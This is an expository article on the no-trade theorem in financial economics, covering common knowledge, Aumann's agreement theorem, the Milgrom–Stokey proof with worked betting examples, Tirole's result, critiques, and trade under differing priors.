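# Noise traders and the no-trade theorem

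## Background: speculation, private information and common knowledge

In the no-trade theorem, Milgrom and Stokey (1982) proved that fully rational traders will not trade merely because some of them have received new private information, provided that their beliefs are suitably aligned and they have already made every deal that would benefit all sides. Real markets do not behave this way, and financial economists usually account for the difference by adding noise traders, whose orders are unrelated to information about an asset's value.

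Suppose someone offers to sell you a share for $50. The seller may have an innocent reason, such as a bill to pay, but may also know something bad about the company, so the offer is some evidence that the share is worth less than $50. Adverse selection is the risk that someone agrees to trade with you because they know something that is bad for you. A seller who meets a keen buyer has a similar worry, that the share is worth more than the price. If both sides reason this way, it is hard to see how they could agree to a trade based only on a difference in information.

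### How much people trade

People nevertheless trade securities in very large volumes. The usual measure is turnover, the value of shares traded in a year divided by the value of all shares outstanding. *Presidential Address* (French 2008) traces turnover for US stocks back to 1926. It stayed near or below 20% a year from 1938 to 1975, then reached 59% in 1990, 173% in 2006 and 215% in 2007. With exchange-traded funds included, the 2007 figure is 284%.

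Recent turnover looks similar. Monthly totals in the *2026 Industry Snapshot* (2026) from FINRA, the US brokers' self-regulatory body, add up to about $138.5 trillion of common stock trading in 2025. SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, put the value of the US stock market at $62.2 trillion at the start of that year and $68.2 trillion at the end in its *Quarterly Report* (2025). Dividing the trading by the average of those two values gives a turnover of roughly 210%. The comparison with 2007 is loose, because French added up monthly ratios and the sources do not cover exactly the same shares. Trading in everything listed on US exchanges, including funds, averaged $828 billion a day in 2025, up from $613 billion in 2022. In *Four Insights From FINRA's 2026 Industry Snapshot*, FINRA's chief economist, Sokobin (2026), attributes the latest rise partly to small investors and volatile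 markets.

French assumed that turnover would be 10% a year if nobody were trying to outguess anybody else. Nearly everyone would then hold the whole market and trade only to put in or take out cash and to keep risk at the level they want. French thought this assumption erred on the high side, yet actual turnover is about twenty times as large.

Part of that gap comes from how trades are counted. A dealer who buys a share and sells it ten minutes later adds two trades to the total. Trading has also become much cheaper. French estimated that its cost fell from 1.46% of the amount traded in 1980 to 0.11% in 2006. But people still need a reason to trade, even when the cost is low. Before costs, one active investor's trading gain is another's loss, and French estimated that investors spent an average of 0.67% of the market's value each year between 1980 and 2006 trying to make those gains. Eyster,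 Rabin and Vayanos (2017), in *Financial Markets where Traders Neglect the Informational Content of Prices*, report that many economists believe volume greatly exceeds what models of fully rational traders can plausibly explain. This view is a judgement, because nobody observes the motive behind each order.

### Why people trade

Speculative trade is trade motivated only by a difference in information or opinion about an asset's value. Milgrom and Stokey begin with a grain trader who receives a private report on the crop halfway through the growing season. If the report is bad and the trader buys grain futures (contracts that set a price now for grain delivered later) hoping the price will rise, the trader is speculating.

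Other people in the same markets have different reasons:

- **Insurance.** A farmer sells futures in the spring so that a fall in the price of grain will not ruin the year.
- **Cash.** A retired couple sells shares to pay for a new roof.
- **Portfolio balance.** A pension fund wants 60% of its money in shares. After a strong year it has 70%, so it sells some.

The farmer, the couple and the fund would all want to trade even if everyone had the same information, and they can trade without making the other side worse off. But in a pure bet on the crop, any money one side wins is money the other side loses.

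In practice, speculative and non-speculative motives mix, and a buyer of futures cannot easily tell the farmer from the trader with the private report. Non-speculative trade therefore makes some speculation possible, but as Eyster and colleagues point out, rational traders who understand adverse selection will keep the total volume tied to non-speculative needs. The needs for insurance, cash and balance would have to be very large to support a turnover above 200%.

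### States, partitions and common knowledge

Theorists need a way to write down who knows what in order to say exactly what a careful trader would infer from an offer. They begin with a list of possible states of the world. Each state describes everything that matters, which in the grain example is the size of the harvest and the contents of the report. An agent's prior is the set of probabilities the agent gives to the states before receiving any private information. After receiving information, the agent discards the states that are no longer possible and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one. These new probabilities are the agent's posterior. If all agents start from the same probabilities, they have a common prior.

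An agent's information partition divides the states into groups that do not overlap. The agent learns which group contains the true state and nothing more. The agent knows an event if the event holds in every state in that group.

Common knowledge is a much stronger condition. It requires each person to know the event, to know that all the others know it, to know that all the others know this too, and so on without end. Two people who watch something happen, and see each other watching, have common knowledge of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* credits Friedell with the first mathematical analysis of the idea, in a 1967 technical report, and David Lewis with the first full philosophical analysis, in 1969. Economists use the version from Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), which replaced the endless list of conditions with a single one.

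That condition uses the meet of the agents' partitions, which is their finest common coarsening. Each group of the meet can be built by starting with one agent's group and repeatedly adding any agent's groups that overlap with it, until there are none left to add. An event is common knowledge in a given state if it holds throughout the group of the meet that contains that state. This is because each further "knows that" brings in another layer of overlapping groups. Agent 1 knows that agent 2 knows an event only if the event holds throughout every group of agent 2 that overlaps with agent 1's group. Continuing the chain eventually covers the whole group of the meet.

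Aumann gives an example with four equally likely states, here called *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. The event *A* occurs in *a* and *d*.

| State | Is *A* true? | Agent 1 learns | Agent 2 learns | Agent 1's probability of *A* | Agent 2's probability of *A* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | yes | *a* or *b* | *a*, *b* or *c* | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| *b* | no | *a* or *b* | *a*, *b* or *c* | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| *c* | no | *c* or *d* | *a*, *b* or *c* | 1/2 | 1/3 |
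| *d* | yes | *c* or *d* | *d* | 1/2 | 1 |

Suppose the true state is *a*. Agent 2's probability for *A* is 1/3, and both agents know this. Agent 1 knows it because the probability is 1/3 in both *a* and *b*. But it is not common knowledge, because agent 2 does not know that agent 1 knows it. Agent 2 cannot rule out *c*, where agent 1 would have learned only "*c* or *d*" and would not know whether agent 2's probability was 1/3 or 1. The meet in this example is a single group of all four states, and agent 2's probability is 1 in *d* rather than 1/3.

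### Aumann's agreement theorem

The two agents in the table have the same prior and know each other's posteriors, yet they disagree. By Aumann's theorem, if two people have a common prior and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge between them, then those posteriors are equal, even if they are based on quite different evidence.

The proof takes a few lines. Let *M* be the group of the meet that contains the true state. *M* consists of whole groups from agent 1's partition. Since agent 1's posterior is common knowledge, it is the same number, *q*₁, in every one of them. So for each such group *P*, the prior probability that *A* and *P* both hold is *q*₁ × *p*(*P*). Adding these up over all the groups in *M* gives

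*p*(*A* and *M*) = *q*₁ × *p*(*M*).

*M* also consists of whole groups from agent 2's partition, so the same sum gives *p*(*A* and *M*) = *q*₂ × *p*(*M*). Both equations use the same prior *p*, and *p*(*M*) is not zero, so *q*₁ = *q*₂.

The table shows where the argument needs common knowledge. Agent 2's posterior is 1/3 in three states and 1 in the fourth. Its average over the whole meet is 1/2, which must equal agent 1's posterior, but agent 2's own posterior is not 1/2 in any state. The agents would reach agreement if they announced their posteriors in turn. If agent 2 announces 1/3 in state *a*, everyone can rule out *d*. Agent 1 then announces 1/2, which rules out *c*, because in *c* agent 1 would now assign *A* probability zero. Agent 2 is left with *a* or *b* and moves to 1/2.

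Aumann illustrates the same process with a coin of unknown bias. Two people start out thinking every bias is equally likely. Each tosses the coin once in private, and one gets heads and the other tails. Their probabilities for heads on the next toss are now 2/3 and 1/3. Once they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both settle on 1/2. If neither knows how many tosses the other has made, one exchange may not be enough, but the theorem implies that they will keep revising their probabilities until they agree.

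The theorem also assumes that each agent knows how the other's partition is drawn. Aumann argued that this assumption does not restrict the theorem, because a full description of a state already includes who learns what in it. The common prior is more contentious. In its defence Aumann cited the game theorist John Harsanyi, who held that people with exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann also admitted that the theorem might count as evidence against Harsanyi's view, since people who respect each other's opinions do disagree strongly. But they may instead disagree because each side suspects the other of systematic errors in reasoning, of the kind that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had described. In that case people could still have a common prior, but they would lack the shared confidence that everybody reasons correctly.

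### From beliefs to trade

Aumann's theorem compares two probabilities, so it does not settle whether people will trade. That also depends on what they own and how they feel about risk. A risk-averse agent prefers $50 for certain to an even chance of $100 or nothing, while a risk-neutral agent is indifferent between the two.

People with identical beliefs can still gain from trade. A farmer who fears a low grain price and a baker who fears a high one may agree about the harvest, yet both are better off fixing the price in advance. Once people have made all such deals, the allocation (who gets what in each state of the world) is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no feasible change would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Insurance and cash needs then give nobody a reason to trade, so speculation is the only remaining motive.

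Disagreement also does not guarantee trade. Milgrom and Stokey note that private information will generally leave traders with different posteriors, yet the traders in their model still do not trade. Geanakoplos (1989) studied agents who make errors in processing information, and found that the conditions that stop them from agreeing to disagree are strictly weaker than those that stop them from speculating. Some of these agents would therefore never knowingly disagree about a probability but could still bet against each other.

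If a share pays one dollar when *A* is true and nothing otherwise, then in state *a* of the table, agent 1 values it at 50 cents and agent 2 at about 33, and each knows the other's valuation. At a price of 40 cents, agent 1 expects to gain 10 cents by buying and agent 2 expects to gain about 7 by selling. Aumann's theorem allows this disagreement because agent 2's posterior is not common knowledge, but it does not determine whether they trade.

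That depends on what each of them infers from the other's willingness to deal. Economists usually assume rational expectations: every agent draws all the correct inferences from prices and other people's behaviour, and rightly believes that everyone else does too. Even then, agreeing to trade at 40 cents publicly reveals less than announcing a probability would, because it shows only that the buyer thinks *A* is at least 40% likely and the seller thinks it is at most 40% likely. Milgrom and Stokey's argument needs only this kind of common knowledge, that a trade is feasible and that everyone involved is willing to make it.

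## The no-trade theorem, its proof and its premises

Milgrom and Stokey describe a state of the world as a pair (θ, *x*). The first part, θ, covers everything that affects what people own or want, such as the size of the harvest. The second part, *x*, covers signals, such as the contents of a crop report. A signal can be evidence about θ, but it does not in itself make anyone richer or poorer.

Each trader *i* starts with an endowment *e*ᵢ(θ), which lists what the trader owns for each value of θ. The trader also has a utility function *U*ᵢ, prior probabilities *p*ᵢ and an information partition. A trade *t* specifies how much each trader gives up or receives. It is feasible if the traders together receive no more than they give up and nobody has to hand over more than they have. In a θ-trade, these amounts depend only on θ. A contract that pays according to the size of the harvest is a θ-trade,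 while a bet on the contents of the crop report is not.

### Statement of the theorem

Theorem 1 has four conditions:

- Every trader is weakly risk-averse, meaning that they never prefer a gamble to receiving its average for certain.
- The starting allocation is Pareto-optimal relative to θ-trades, as the traders judge it before they receive any private information.
- The traders have concordant beliefs.
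- It is common knowledge that *t* is a feasible θ-trade and that every trader likes *t* at least as much as not trading.

If all four hold, every trader is indifferent between *t* and not trading. If the traders are also strictly risk-averse, meaning they always prefer the certain average to the gamble, then *t* is the zero trade.

Beliefs are concordant when all traders agree on how likely each signal is for each value of θ, or in symbols

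*p*₁(*x* | θ) = *p*₂(*x* | θ) = … = *p*ₙ(*x* | θ).

This is weaker than a common prior, because it lets traders disagree about θ itself. Suppose an optimist thinks a new drug has a 70% chance of working and a sceptic thinks 40%. They agree that a trial would succeed 80% of the time if the drug works and 20% of the time if it does not. A successful trial moves the optimist to about 90% and the sceptic to about 73%. This multiplies each trader's odds by four, so the optimist's odds remain 3.5 times the sceptic's. They had a reason to bet before the trial, but once they have bet the amount that suits them both, the result gives them no reason to change the bet.

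### The proof

The proof assumes that some trader strictly gains from *t* and derives a contradiction. As in the proof of Aumann's theorem, let *M* be the group of the meet that contains the true state.

1. Since it is common knowledge that everyone accepts *t*, everyone accepts it throughout *M*. *M* consists of whole groups from trader *i*'s partition, so for each such group *P*,

   E[*U*ᵢ(θ, *e*ᵢ + *t*ᵢ) | *P*] ≥ E[*U*ᵢ(θ, *e*ᵢ) | *P*],

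   where trader *i* uses their own probabilities to calculate the expectations. For the trader who gains, the inequality is strict in the group that contains the true state.

2. Now restrict the trade to *M*. Let *t*\* be the same as *t* in every state in *M* and zero in every other state. This is feasible, because the traders carry out either the whole of *t* or none of it.

3. Go back to the time before the traders had private information. Multiply each inequality in step 1 by trader *i*'s prior probability of *P*, and add up over all the groups. Outside *M* the trade changes nothing. So every trader would have liked *t*\* at least as much as no trade, and one would have strictly preferred it.

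4. *t*\* may not be a θ-trade, because signals can determine whether the state is in *M*. So replace it with its average for each θ, which is *t*\*\*(θ) = *p*(*M* | θ) × *t*(θ). Concordant beliefs ensure that all traders calculate the same *p*(*M* | θ), so the amounts still balance and *t*\*\* is feasible. Since the traders are weakly risk-averse, each likes the average at least as much as the gamble.

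5. The traders could therefore have agreed on *t*\*\* before they received any information. It is a feasible θ-trade that helps someone and hurts nobody. But the starting allocation was Pareto-optimal, so no such trade exists.

This proves everyone is indifferent. Now suppose the traders are strictly risk-averse and *t* would move goods in some state that is still possible. By the same steps, everyone likes *t*\*\* at least as much as no trade. A strictly risk-averse trader prefers the midpoint between two different outcomes to an even gamble between them, so carrying out half of *t*\*\* would make the traders involved strictly better off, which again contradicts Pareto-optimality.

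Morris (2009) points out in *Trade and Information* that the key step is the same as in Aumann's proof. Someone who would agree to a trade in each of their groups in *M* would also agree if they knew only *M*. The traders would therefore all still agree if none of them had private information, so the trade would have to benefit them for some other reason. Premises about the starting allocation rule those reasons out.

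### Six premises

Some of the theorem's conditions combine several assumptions. Written out separately, they are:

1. Every trader is at least weakly risk-averse.
2. The starting allocation is Pareto-optimal before private information arrives, so nobody still needs insurance or cash.
3. Beliefs are concordant.
4. Each trader handles their own information correctly. Their information takes the form of a partition, they update by Bayes' rule and they maximise expected utility.
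5. Everyone who takes part in a trade likes it at least as much as not trading, given what they know.
6. It is common knowledge that premise 5 holds and that the trade is feasible.

Milgrom and Stokey build premise 4 into their model and treat premises 5 and 6 as a single condition, but the last two can fail separately. Someone who sells at random violates premise 5. Traders who are all rational but suspect each other of being irrational violate only premise 6.

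The proof uses premises 1 and 3 only in step 4, to turn *t*\* into a θ-trade. If people could already sign contracts that depended on the signals as well as on θ, *t*\* itself would contradict Pareto-optimality and the proof could stop at step 3. *Preferences, common knowledge and speculative trade* develops this case. With a market for every contingency and commonly known partitions, the no-trade result requires only that preferences are additive across states, as expected utility is, which lets step 3 add up the groups. It does not require risk aversion or agreement about how to interpret information. The paper also proves the converse, that a no-trade result implies preferences of this kind. But contracts that depend on private signals, such as what a rival's analyst concludes, are hard to sign. Milgrom and Stokey assume only that claims on θ are allocated efficiently, so they need premises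 1 and 3.

The timing in premise 2 also matters. Brunnermeier (2007), in *Asset Pricing under Asymmetric Information*, distinguishes efficiency before information arrives, efficiency once each trader has a private signal, and efficiency once everyone knows the state. An allocation that is efficient at one stage remains efficient at later ones, but it may not have been efficient earlier. Suppose the farmer and the baker missed the chance to fix the grain price in advance. Once the price is known, any payment between them hurts one of them, so the allocation is now efficient even though it wasn't before. Brunnermeier credits Holmström and Myerson with a proof of the no-trade theorem that uses this ordering. An allocation that was efficient before information arrived is still efficient when traders judge it with their private information, so they cannot all agree to leave it. Koutsougeras and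 Yannelis (2016), in *A Note on Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, restate the theorem because there are several definitions of efficiency under asymmetric information to choose from.

Morris raises a more awkward problem with the common prior, which many versions of the theorem use in place of premise 3. If the traders have always had private information, the prior only describes their current beliefs. Morris cites Feinberg's 2000 result that, on this reading, traders have a common prior if and only if they cannot have common knowledge that they are willing to bet. The no-trade theorem is then close to circular, since its premise is equivalent to its conclusion. The problem is less serious if there was a time before the traders had private information. For example, if grain traders shared a view of the crop in spring and signed contracts then, one can describe their spring beliefs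 without mentioning whether they would bet in July.

### The Milgrom–Stokey bet

Milgrom and Stokey illustrate premise 6 with a bet between two agents. Agent 2 pays agent 1 one dollar if θ = 1 and receives one dollar from agent 1 if θ = 2. There are five possible signals, and both agents start with the same probabilities. Agent 1 learns the exact signal only when it is 5, and agent 2 only when it is 1.

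| *x* | Probability of *x* with θ = 1 | Probability of *x* with θ = 2 | Chance of θ = 1 given *x* | Agent 1 learns | Agent 1's chance of winning | Agent 2 learns | Agent 2's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 80% | 1 or 2 | 5/9 | 1 | 1/5 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 25% | 1 or 2 | 5/9 | 2 or 3 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 50% | 3 or 4 | 2/3 | 2 or 3 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 75% | 3 or 4 | 2/3 | 4 or 5 | 5/9 |
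| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 20% | 5 | 1/5 | 4 or 5 | 5/9 |

The columns for θ = 1 and θ = 2 each add up to 0.50, so the bet is fair before anyone learns anything. The agents are risk-neutral, so each accepts if they think their chance of winning is above one half. Suppose the true signal is *x* = 3.

Naive agents look only at their own information. Agent 1 knows that *x* is 3 or 4 and calculates the chance of winning as 0.20/0.30, or 2/3. Agent 2 knows that *x* is 2 or 3 and also gets 2/3. Both accept the bet, and each expects to gain 33 cents, although one side's gain is the other's loss.

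Naive agents also make the bet at *x* = 2 and *x* = 4, so it goes ahead half the time. At *x* = 2, agent 1 expects to gain 11 cents but loses 50 on average. At *x* = 4, agent 2 makes the same mistake.

With **one step of sophistication**, agent 1 considers what agent 2's acceptance reveals, while treating agent 2 as naive. If *x* is 3, agent 2 has a 2/3 chance of winning and accepts. If *x* is 4, agent 2 has a 5/9 chance and also accepts. So agent 1 learns nothing from the acceptance and still accepts. Agent 2 reasons the same way and accepts too.

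Milgrom and Stokey follow this reasoning only at *x* = 3, but it changes what the agents do at other signals. When agent 1 knows that *x* is 1 or 2, agent 2's acceptance rules out 1, because agent 2 would have known that *x* was 1 and refused. That leaves *x* = 2, where agent 1 has only a 25% chance of winning, so agent 1 refuses. Agent 2 refuses after learning "4 or 5" for the mirror-image reason. Both agents now accept the bet only at *x* = 3, where they are still wrongly confident.

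**Rational expectations.** Each agent now takes into account that the other reasons this way too. Agent 1 knows that *x* is 3 or 4 and realises that agent 2 would refuse at 4, so the bet can take effect only at *x* = 3, where the chance of θ = 1 is exactly one half. Agent 2 reaches the same conclusion. Both are risk-neutral, so they are indifferent and may or may not go ahead. If they were even slightly risk-averse, both would refuse.

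| Reasoning | Agent 1 accepts after learning | Agent 2 accepts after learning | The bet goes ahead at | Share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | "1 or 2", "3 or 4" | "2 or 3", "4 or 5" | *x* = 2, 3, 4 | 50% |
| One step | "3 or 4" | "2 or 3" | *x* = 3 | 10% |
| Rational expectations, risk-neutral | "3 or 4" (indifferent) | "2 or 3" (indifferent) | *x* = 3 at most | 10% at most |
| Rational expectations, slightly risk-averse | never | never | never | 0% |

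Slight risk aversion would not stop naive or one-step agents at *x* = 3, because they think the odds are well in their favour.

At *x* = 3, the naive agents each know that both will accept, but this is not common knowledge. Agent 1 cannot rule out *x* = 4, where agent 2 would think that *x* might be 5, and at 5 agent 1 would refuse. So agent 1 does not know that agent 2 knows that agent 1 will accept. Continuing the chain links all five signals, so the meet is a single group that includes two signals at which someone refuses.

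Real traders could hardly have literal common knowledge of anything. According to Morris, it is not enough for the theorem that everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on, up to some large but finite number of repetitions. But an approximate version holds, with some qualifications, if everyone is nearly certain, is nearly certain that everyone else is nearly certain, and so on without end.

Fudenberg and Levine (2005), in *Learning and Belief Based Trade*, replace reasoning about other people's reasoning with learning from experience. Their traders meet repeatedly, and each time a new state is drawn at random from the same distribution. The traders are strictly risk-averse, the endowments are efficient, and each trader can tell what they would have got by not trading. If differences in information are the only reason for trade, someone must be doing worse than they would by staying out.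 That trader eventually notices and stops, so in the long run all trade dies away.

The bet suggests how this could happen. Suppose two naive agents repeat it many times. Agent 1 would find that the bets that go ahead after "1 or 2" win only a quarter of the time, and would start refusing them. Agent 2 would learn to refuse after "4 or 5". Each agent would then win only half of the remaining bets, and a risk-averse agent would eventually refuse those too. Neither has to think about what the other knows. But this learning takes many repetitions of the same situation with the same people, and trade might never stop in a market that keeps attracting newcomers.

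### What price changes reveal

Milgrom and Stokey's other two theorems concern markets that open once before the private signals arrive and again afterward. By Theorem 1, the traders can keep their first-round allocation in the second round, though prices can still change.

Let *q*(θ) be the first-round price of a claim that pays out if θ occurs. Let *Q* be the traders' pooled information, or what they would know if they told each other everything. According to Theorem 2, there is always a rational expectations equilibrium in which nobody trades and the new prices are

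*q̂*(θ) = *q*(θ) × *p*(*Q* | θ).

Only relative prices matter. The price of the claim on each value of θ rises or falls according to how well that value explains the pooled information, so a trader who sees the change in prices learns everything the pooled information reveals about θ.

Suppose that the two agents in the Milgrom–Stokey bet could trade two claims, one paying a dollar if θ = 1 and the other paying a dollar if θ = 2. Each claim costs 50 cents in the first round. Together, the agents' information identifies *x* exactly. If *x* = 4, the probability of that signal is 0.15/0.50 = 0.30 when θ = 1 and 0.05/0.50 = 0.10 when θ = 2. The claim on θ = 1 therefore becomes three times as expensive as the other, at 75 cents against 25. For *x* = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the price of the claim on θ = 1 would be 80, 25, 50, 75 and 20 cents respectively. These prices are all different, so anyone who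 sees the price can infer *x*.

Traders can learn even from a price that doesn't change. When *x* = 3, agent 1's own information implies a 2/3 chance that θ = 1. But agent 1 sees that the price is still 50 cents and infers that *x* cannot be 4, because the price would then have risen to 75 cents. Agent 1's probability that θ = 1 therefore returns to 1/2.

Theorem 3 covers equilibria in which prices may reveal only part of the information. It assumes that traders are strictly risk-averse, have smooth utility functions and own something in every state. In the first round, each trader buys and sells until the relative price of any two claims matches their relative value to that trader:

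[*p*ᵢ(θ) × *U*ᵢ′(θ)] / [*p*ᵢ(θ′) × *U*ᵢ′(θ′)] = *q*(θ) / *q*(θ′).

Here *U*ᵢ′ is marginal utility, the benefit to the trader of owning slightly more. The same equation holds in the second round with the trader's posterior, written πᵢ, and the new prices. Because nobody has traded, marginal utilities are unchanged. Dividing one equation by the other removes them:

πᵢ(θ) / πᵢ(θ′) = [*p*ᵢ(θ) / *p*ᵢ(θ′)] × [*q̂*(θ) / *q̂*(θ′)] ÷ [*q*(θ) / *q*(θ′)].

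So traders can calculate their posterior odds by multiplying their prior odds by the change in relative prices. The formula does not include the private signal. In Milgrom and Stokey's words, price information "swamps" it, so a trader who has seen the new prices can ignore it. The change in prices also does not depend on anyone's tastes, wealth or prior. Someone who saw only one set of prices would have to separate the effect of news from the effects of all three.

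Earlier economists, including Hirshleifer and Marshall, had argued that a person with private information could profit by trading on it at almost unchanged prices, because one person is small relative to the market. Milgrom and Stokey reply that under rational expectations a trader with new information is never small, because any attempt to use the information puts it into the price.

### Kreps and Tirole

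Milgrom and Stokey had already circulated their result in a 1979 discussion paper. Before them, Kreps (1977) had shown in *A note on "fulfilled expectations" equilibria* that pure speculation is impossible in a market that opens once. Tirole (1982) restated Kreps's result in *On the Possibility of Speculation under Rational Expectations* and extended it to markets that open repeatedly.

Tirole's proof is shorter than Milgrom and Stokey's because the trade is a zero-sum game. Trader *i* buys *y*ᵢ units of an asset at price *p* (*y*ᵢ is negative for a sale), and each unit is later worth *v*. The trader's gain is *G*ᵢ = (*v* − *p*) × *y*ᵢ. Since every purchase is someone else's sale, the gains add up to zero.

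Each trader could have stayed out, so the expected utility of trading must be at least the utility of gaining nothing. Xandri Antuna (2011), in *Notes on "On the Possibility of Speculation under Rational Expectations"*, writes out the next step using Jensen's inequality, by which someone who is not risk-loving gets at least as much utility from the average of a gamble as from the gamble itself:

*u*(E[*G*ᵢ]) ≥ E[*u*(*G*ᵢ)] ≥ *u*(0), and so E[*G*ᵢ] ≥ 0.

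This holds for every signal that trader *i* might have received, given the price, so it also holds on average over those signals, when the price is the only information. Given only the price, which all traders see, their expected gains add up to zero. None is negative, so all are zero. Each trader's expected gain must then be zero for every individual signal too, because no signal gives a negative expected gain to offset a positive one. Risk-averse traders will not take a gamble with no expected gain, though risk-neutral traders may, as in the Milgrom–Stokey bet at *x* = 3.

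Tirole gives the example of a seminar speaker who states a proposition and offers to bet on it. Listeners with no special knowledge decline, because the speaker has worked on the topic. The only listeners willing to bet are those with a counterexample in mind. The speaker realises this and withdraws the offer.

The zero-sum argument requires a "purely speculative" market, one with no insurance motive. Tirole notes, following Kreps, that the price can itself create such a motive, because the information in it may link what a trader already owns to the asset's return. He therefore assumes that traders' initial positions are uncorrelated with both the return and the signals. He also assumes a common prior and a single market price. Milgrom and Stokey allow any goods, any trading process and disagreement about θ, if the allocation is already efficient. Fudenberg and Levine describe the difference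 in terms of game theory. With a common prior, risk aversion and an efficient start, there is no trade in a Nash equilibrium, where each trader responds optimally to what the others actually do. They say Milgrom and Stokey replaced that equilibrium assumption with common knowledge that everyone prefers the trade.

At the time, economists had two rival explanations of speculation. One, which Tirole associates with Working, was that people speculate because their beliefs differ. The other, due to Keynes and Hicks, was that speculation moves risk to those most willing to bear it. Tirole's result is consistent with the second explanation but contradicts the first when beliefs differ only because people have different information.

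People might also buy an asset because they hope to sell it to someone else for more. Tirole calls the difference between an asset's price and the value of its expected future dividends a price bubble. If everyone knows when the market will end, no bubble can exist among the people who are trading. The asset is worthless after its last dividend, so buyers at the previous date will pay only for that dividend, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier date. In a market with no final date, bubbles can exist if traders look only one period ahead. Tirole argues that such traders have inconsistent plans, because each has to sell out at some point to realise the profit, and a finite group of people cannot all do so. When traders plan over the whole future, the price equals the value of expected dividends for every trader, even if they cannot sell short (sell borrowed shares).

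### The price-formation objection

Milgrom and Stokey end their paper with two questions they call disturbing. Why would anyone gather information they cannot profit from? And how does information get into prices if the people who have it do not trade? They say that answering these questions requires a model of how prices form, but that the no-trade theorem applies to every such model with rational expectations.

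The economist David Glasner thinks that this assumption removes the need for a model of price formation. Kenneth Arrow pointed out in the 1950s that economic theory describes equilibrium prices without explaining how a market reaches them. In *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021), Glasner argues that rational expectations hide this gap by assuming that every agent can already calculate the equilibrium price. He thinks the theorem would have been an important argument if Milgrom and Stokey had presented it as a reductio ad absurdum of rational expectations, because it implies that private information is never valuable, which he considers obviously false.

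The objection is strong against Theorem 2. When *x* = 4 in the example above, the claim on θ = 1 is worth about 67 cents on agent 1's own information and about 44 cents on agent 2's, but the equilibrium price is 75 cents, higher than either. Milgrom and Stokey prove that if the price were 75 cents, both agents would draw the right conclusion from it and be content not to trade, but they do not describe any quotes or bids that would bring it there. The agents could reach 75% by announcing their probabilities in turn, as in Aumann's examples, though neither earns anything by telling the truth. If agent 1 announced 2/3, agent 2 would learn that *x* is 3 or 4 and, already knowing that it is 4 or 5, would conclude that it is 4.

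Theorem 1 is less exposed. Glasner describes the no-trade theorem as a claim that nobody will trade at prices other than equilibrium prices, but prices appear in neither the statement nor the proof of Theorem 1, and the bet has fixed stakes. The proof applies whether people reach a deal by auction, by haggling or through a dealer, as long as it is common knowledge that they all accept it. How their acceptance becomes common knowledge is an open question. In *The Explanatory Gap and Mengerian Subjectivism*, Glasner argues that rational expectations are a property of an equilibrium, not something individuals have because they are rational. This is a fair point about premise 6, since one trader's rationality guarantees nothing about the others. Fudenberg and Levine's learning process is one way to reach the same outcome without that premise, although it is slow.

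Glasner also objects that traders cannot infer much from a price change, because it could have several causes. This is not a problem within Milgrom and Stokey's model, where only information changes between the two rounds, so only information can move relative prices. In real markets, if a pension fund sells shares to rebalance its portfolio, the price may fall although there is no bad news, and traders who see the fall cannot be sure what caused it.

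Since the proof is valid, trade based purely on private information shows that at least one premise is false, though not necessarily the premise of rational expectations. Tirole listed four exceptions: some traders may enjoy risk, have different priors, need insurance, or trade with people who are irrational or whose orders do not depend on the price. High trading volume is compatible with any of them.

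## How fully rational agents can still trade

Some of the theorem's premises can fail without anyone making a mistake. Traders may start from different priors, they may still need insurance, or a trade may give them something besides the asset. Trades made for these reasons can be explained without noise traders.

### Different priors

New information leads to new trade only if people disagree about how to interpret it. In the drug example, the optimist and the sceptic have concordant beliefs, meaning they interpret new information the same way, so it gives neither of them a reason to change their bets.

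Suppose the two agents in the Milgrom–Stokey bet interpret the signal *x* = 3 differently. Agent 1 thinks it makes θ = 1 60% likely, and agent 2 thinks 40%. Each makes a small offsetting change in their beliefs at a neighbouring signal, so the bet still looks fair in advance. They reason as before that the bet can go ahead only at *x* = 3, but now each expects to win 60% of the time and gain 20 cents on average. Each knows that the other expects this. Slight risk aversion no longer stops them, and the bet goes ahead 10% of the time.

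Agent 1 bets on θ = 1 because of the disagreement, while the private signals only determine when the bet happens. *Disagreement, Information, and Trade* finds more generally that, in zero-sum settings with a wide choice of contracts, trade follows the direction of the disagreement regardless of who holds the private information.

Morris (1994), in *Trade with Heterogeneous Prior Beliefs and Asymmetric Information*, worked out which differences in priors lead to trade, depending on the contracts people can sign. As Zhang (2011) explains in slides on the paper, if contracts can depend on everyone's signals, an efficient starting allocation remains efficient only if beliefs are concordant. But when signals are private, contracts can depend only on what people report, which rules out some trades because people may lie.

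Morris gives an example in *Trade and Information*. Alice sees a signal about whether a price will be low or high, and Bob sees nothing. Alice thinks the signal is right 3/4 of the time, and Bob thinks it is right 2/3 of the time. They agree that Alice will predict the price. Bob will pay her $24 if she is right, and she will pay him $60 if she is wrong. Alice expects to gain $3, and Bob expects to gain $4. Alice has no reason to lie, since she would expect to lose $39 by predicting the opposite of her signal.

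The trade fails if their opinions are swapped, so that Alice trusts the signal less than Bob does, and the payments are reversed. If Alice reports honestly, she expects to gain $4 and Bob expects to gain $3. But she could expect $32 by deliberately predicting the wrong outcome. Bob realises this and refuses to trade. So they trade when Alice is overconfident relative to Bob, but not when she is underconfident, whichever of them is right about the signal.

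### When a common prior exists

Some differences in priors have no effect on behaviour. In *Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade*, Hellman and Pintér (2024) give an example with five states. Player 1 learns whether the state is one of the first three or one of the last two. Player 2's prior gives every state a probability of 1/5. Player 1's prior gives 1/6 to each of the first three and 1/4 to each of the last two. Under either prior, once player 1 learns which group the state is in, the states in that group are equally likely. The priors differ only in how likely each group is, which no longer matters once player 1 knows the group.

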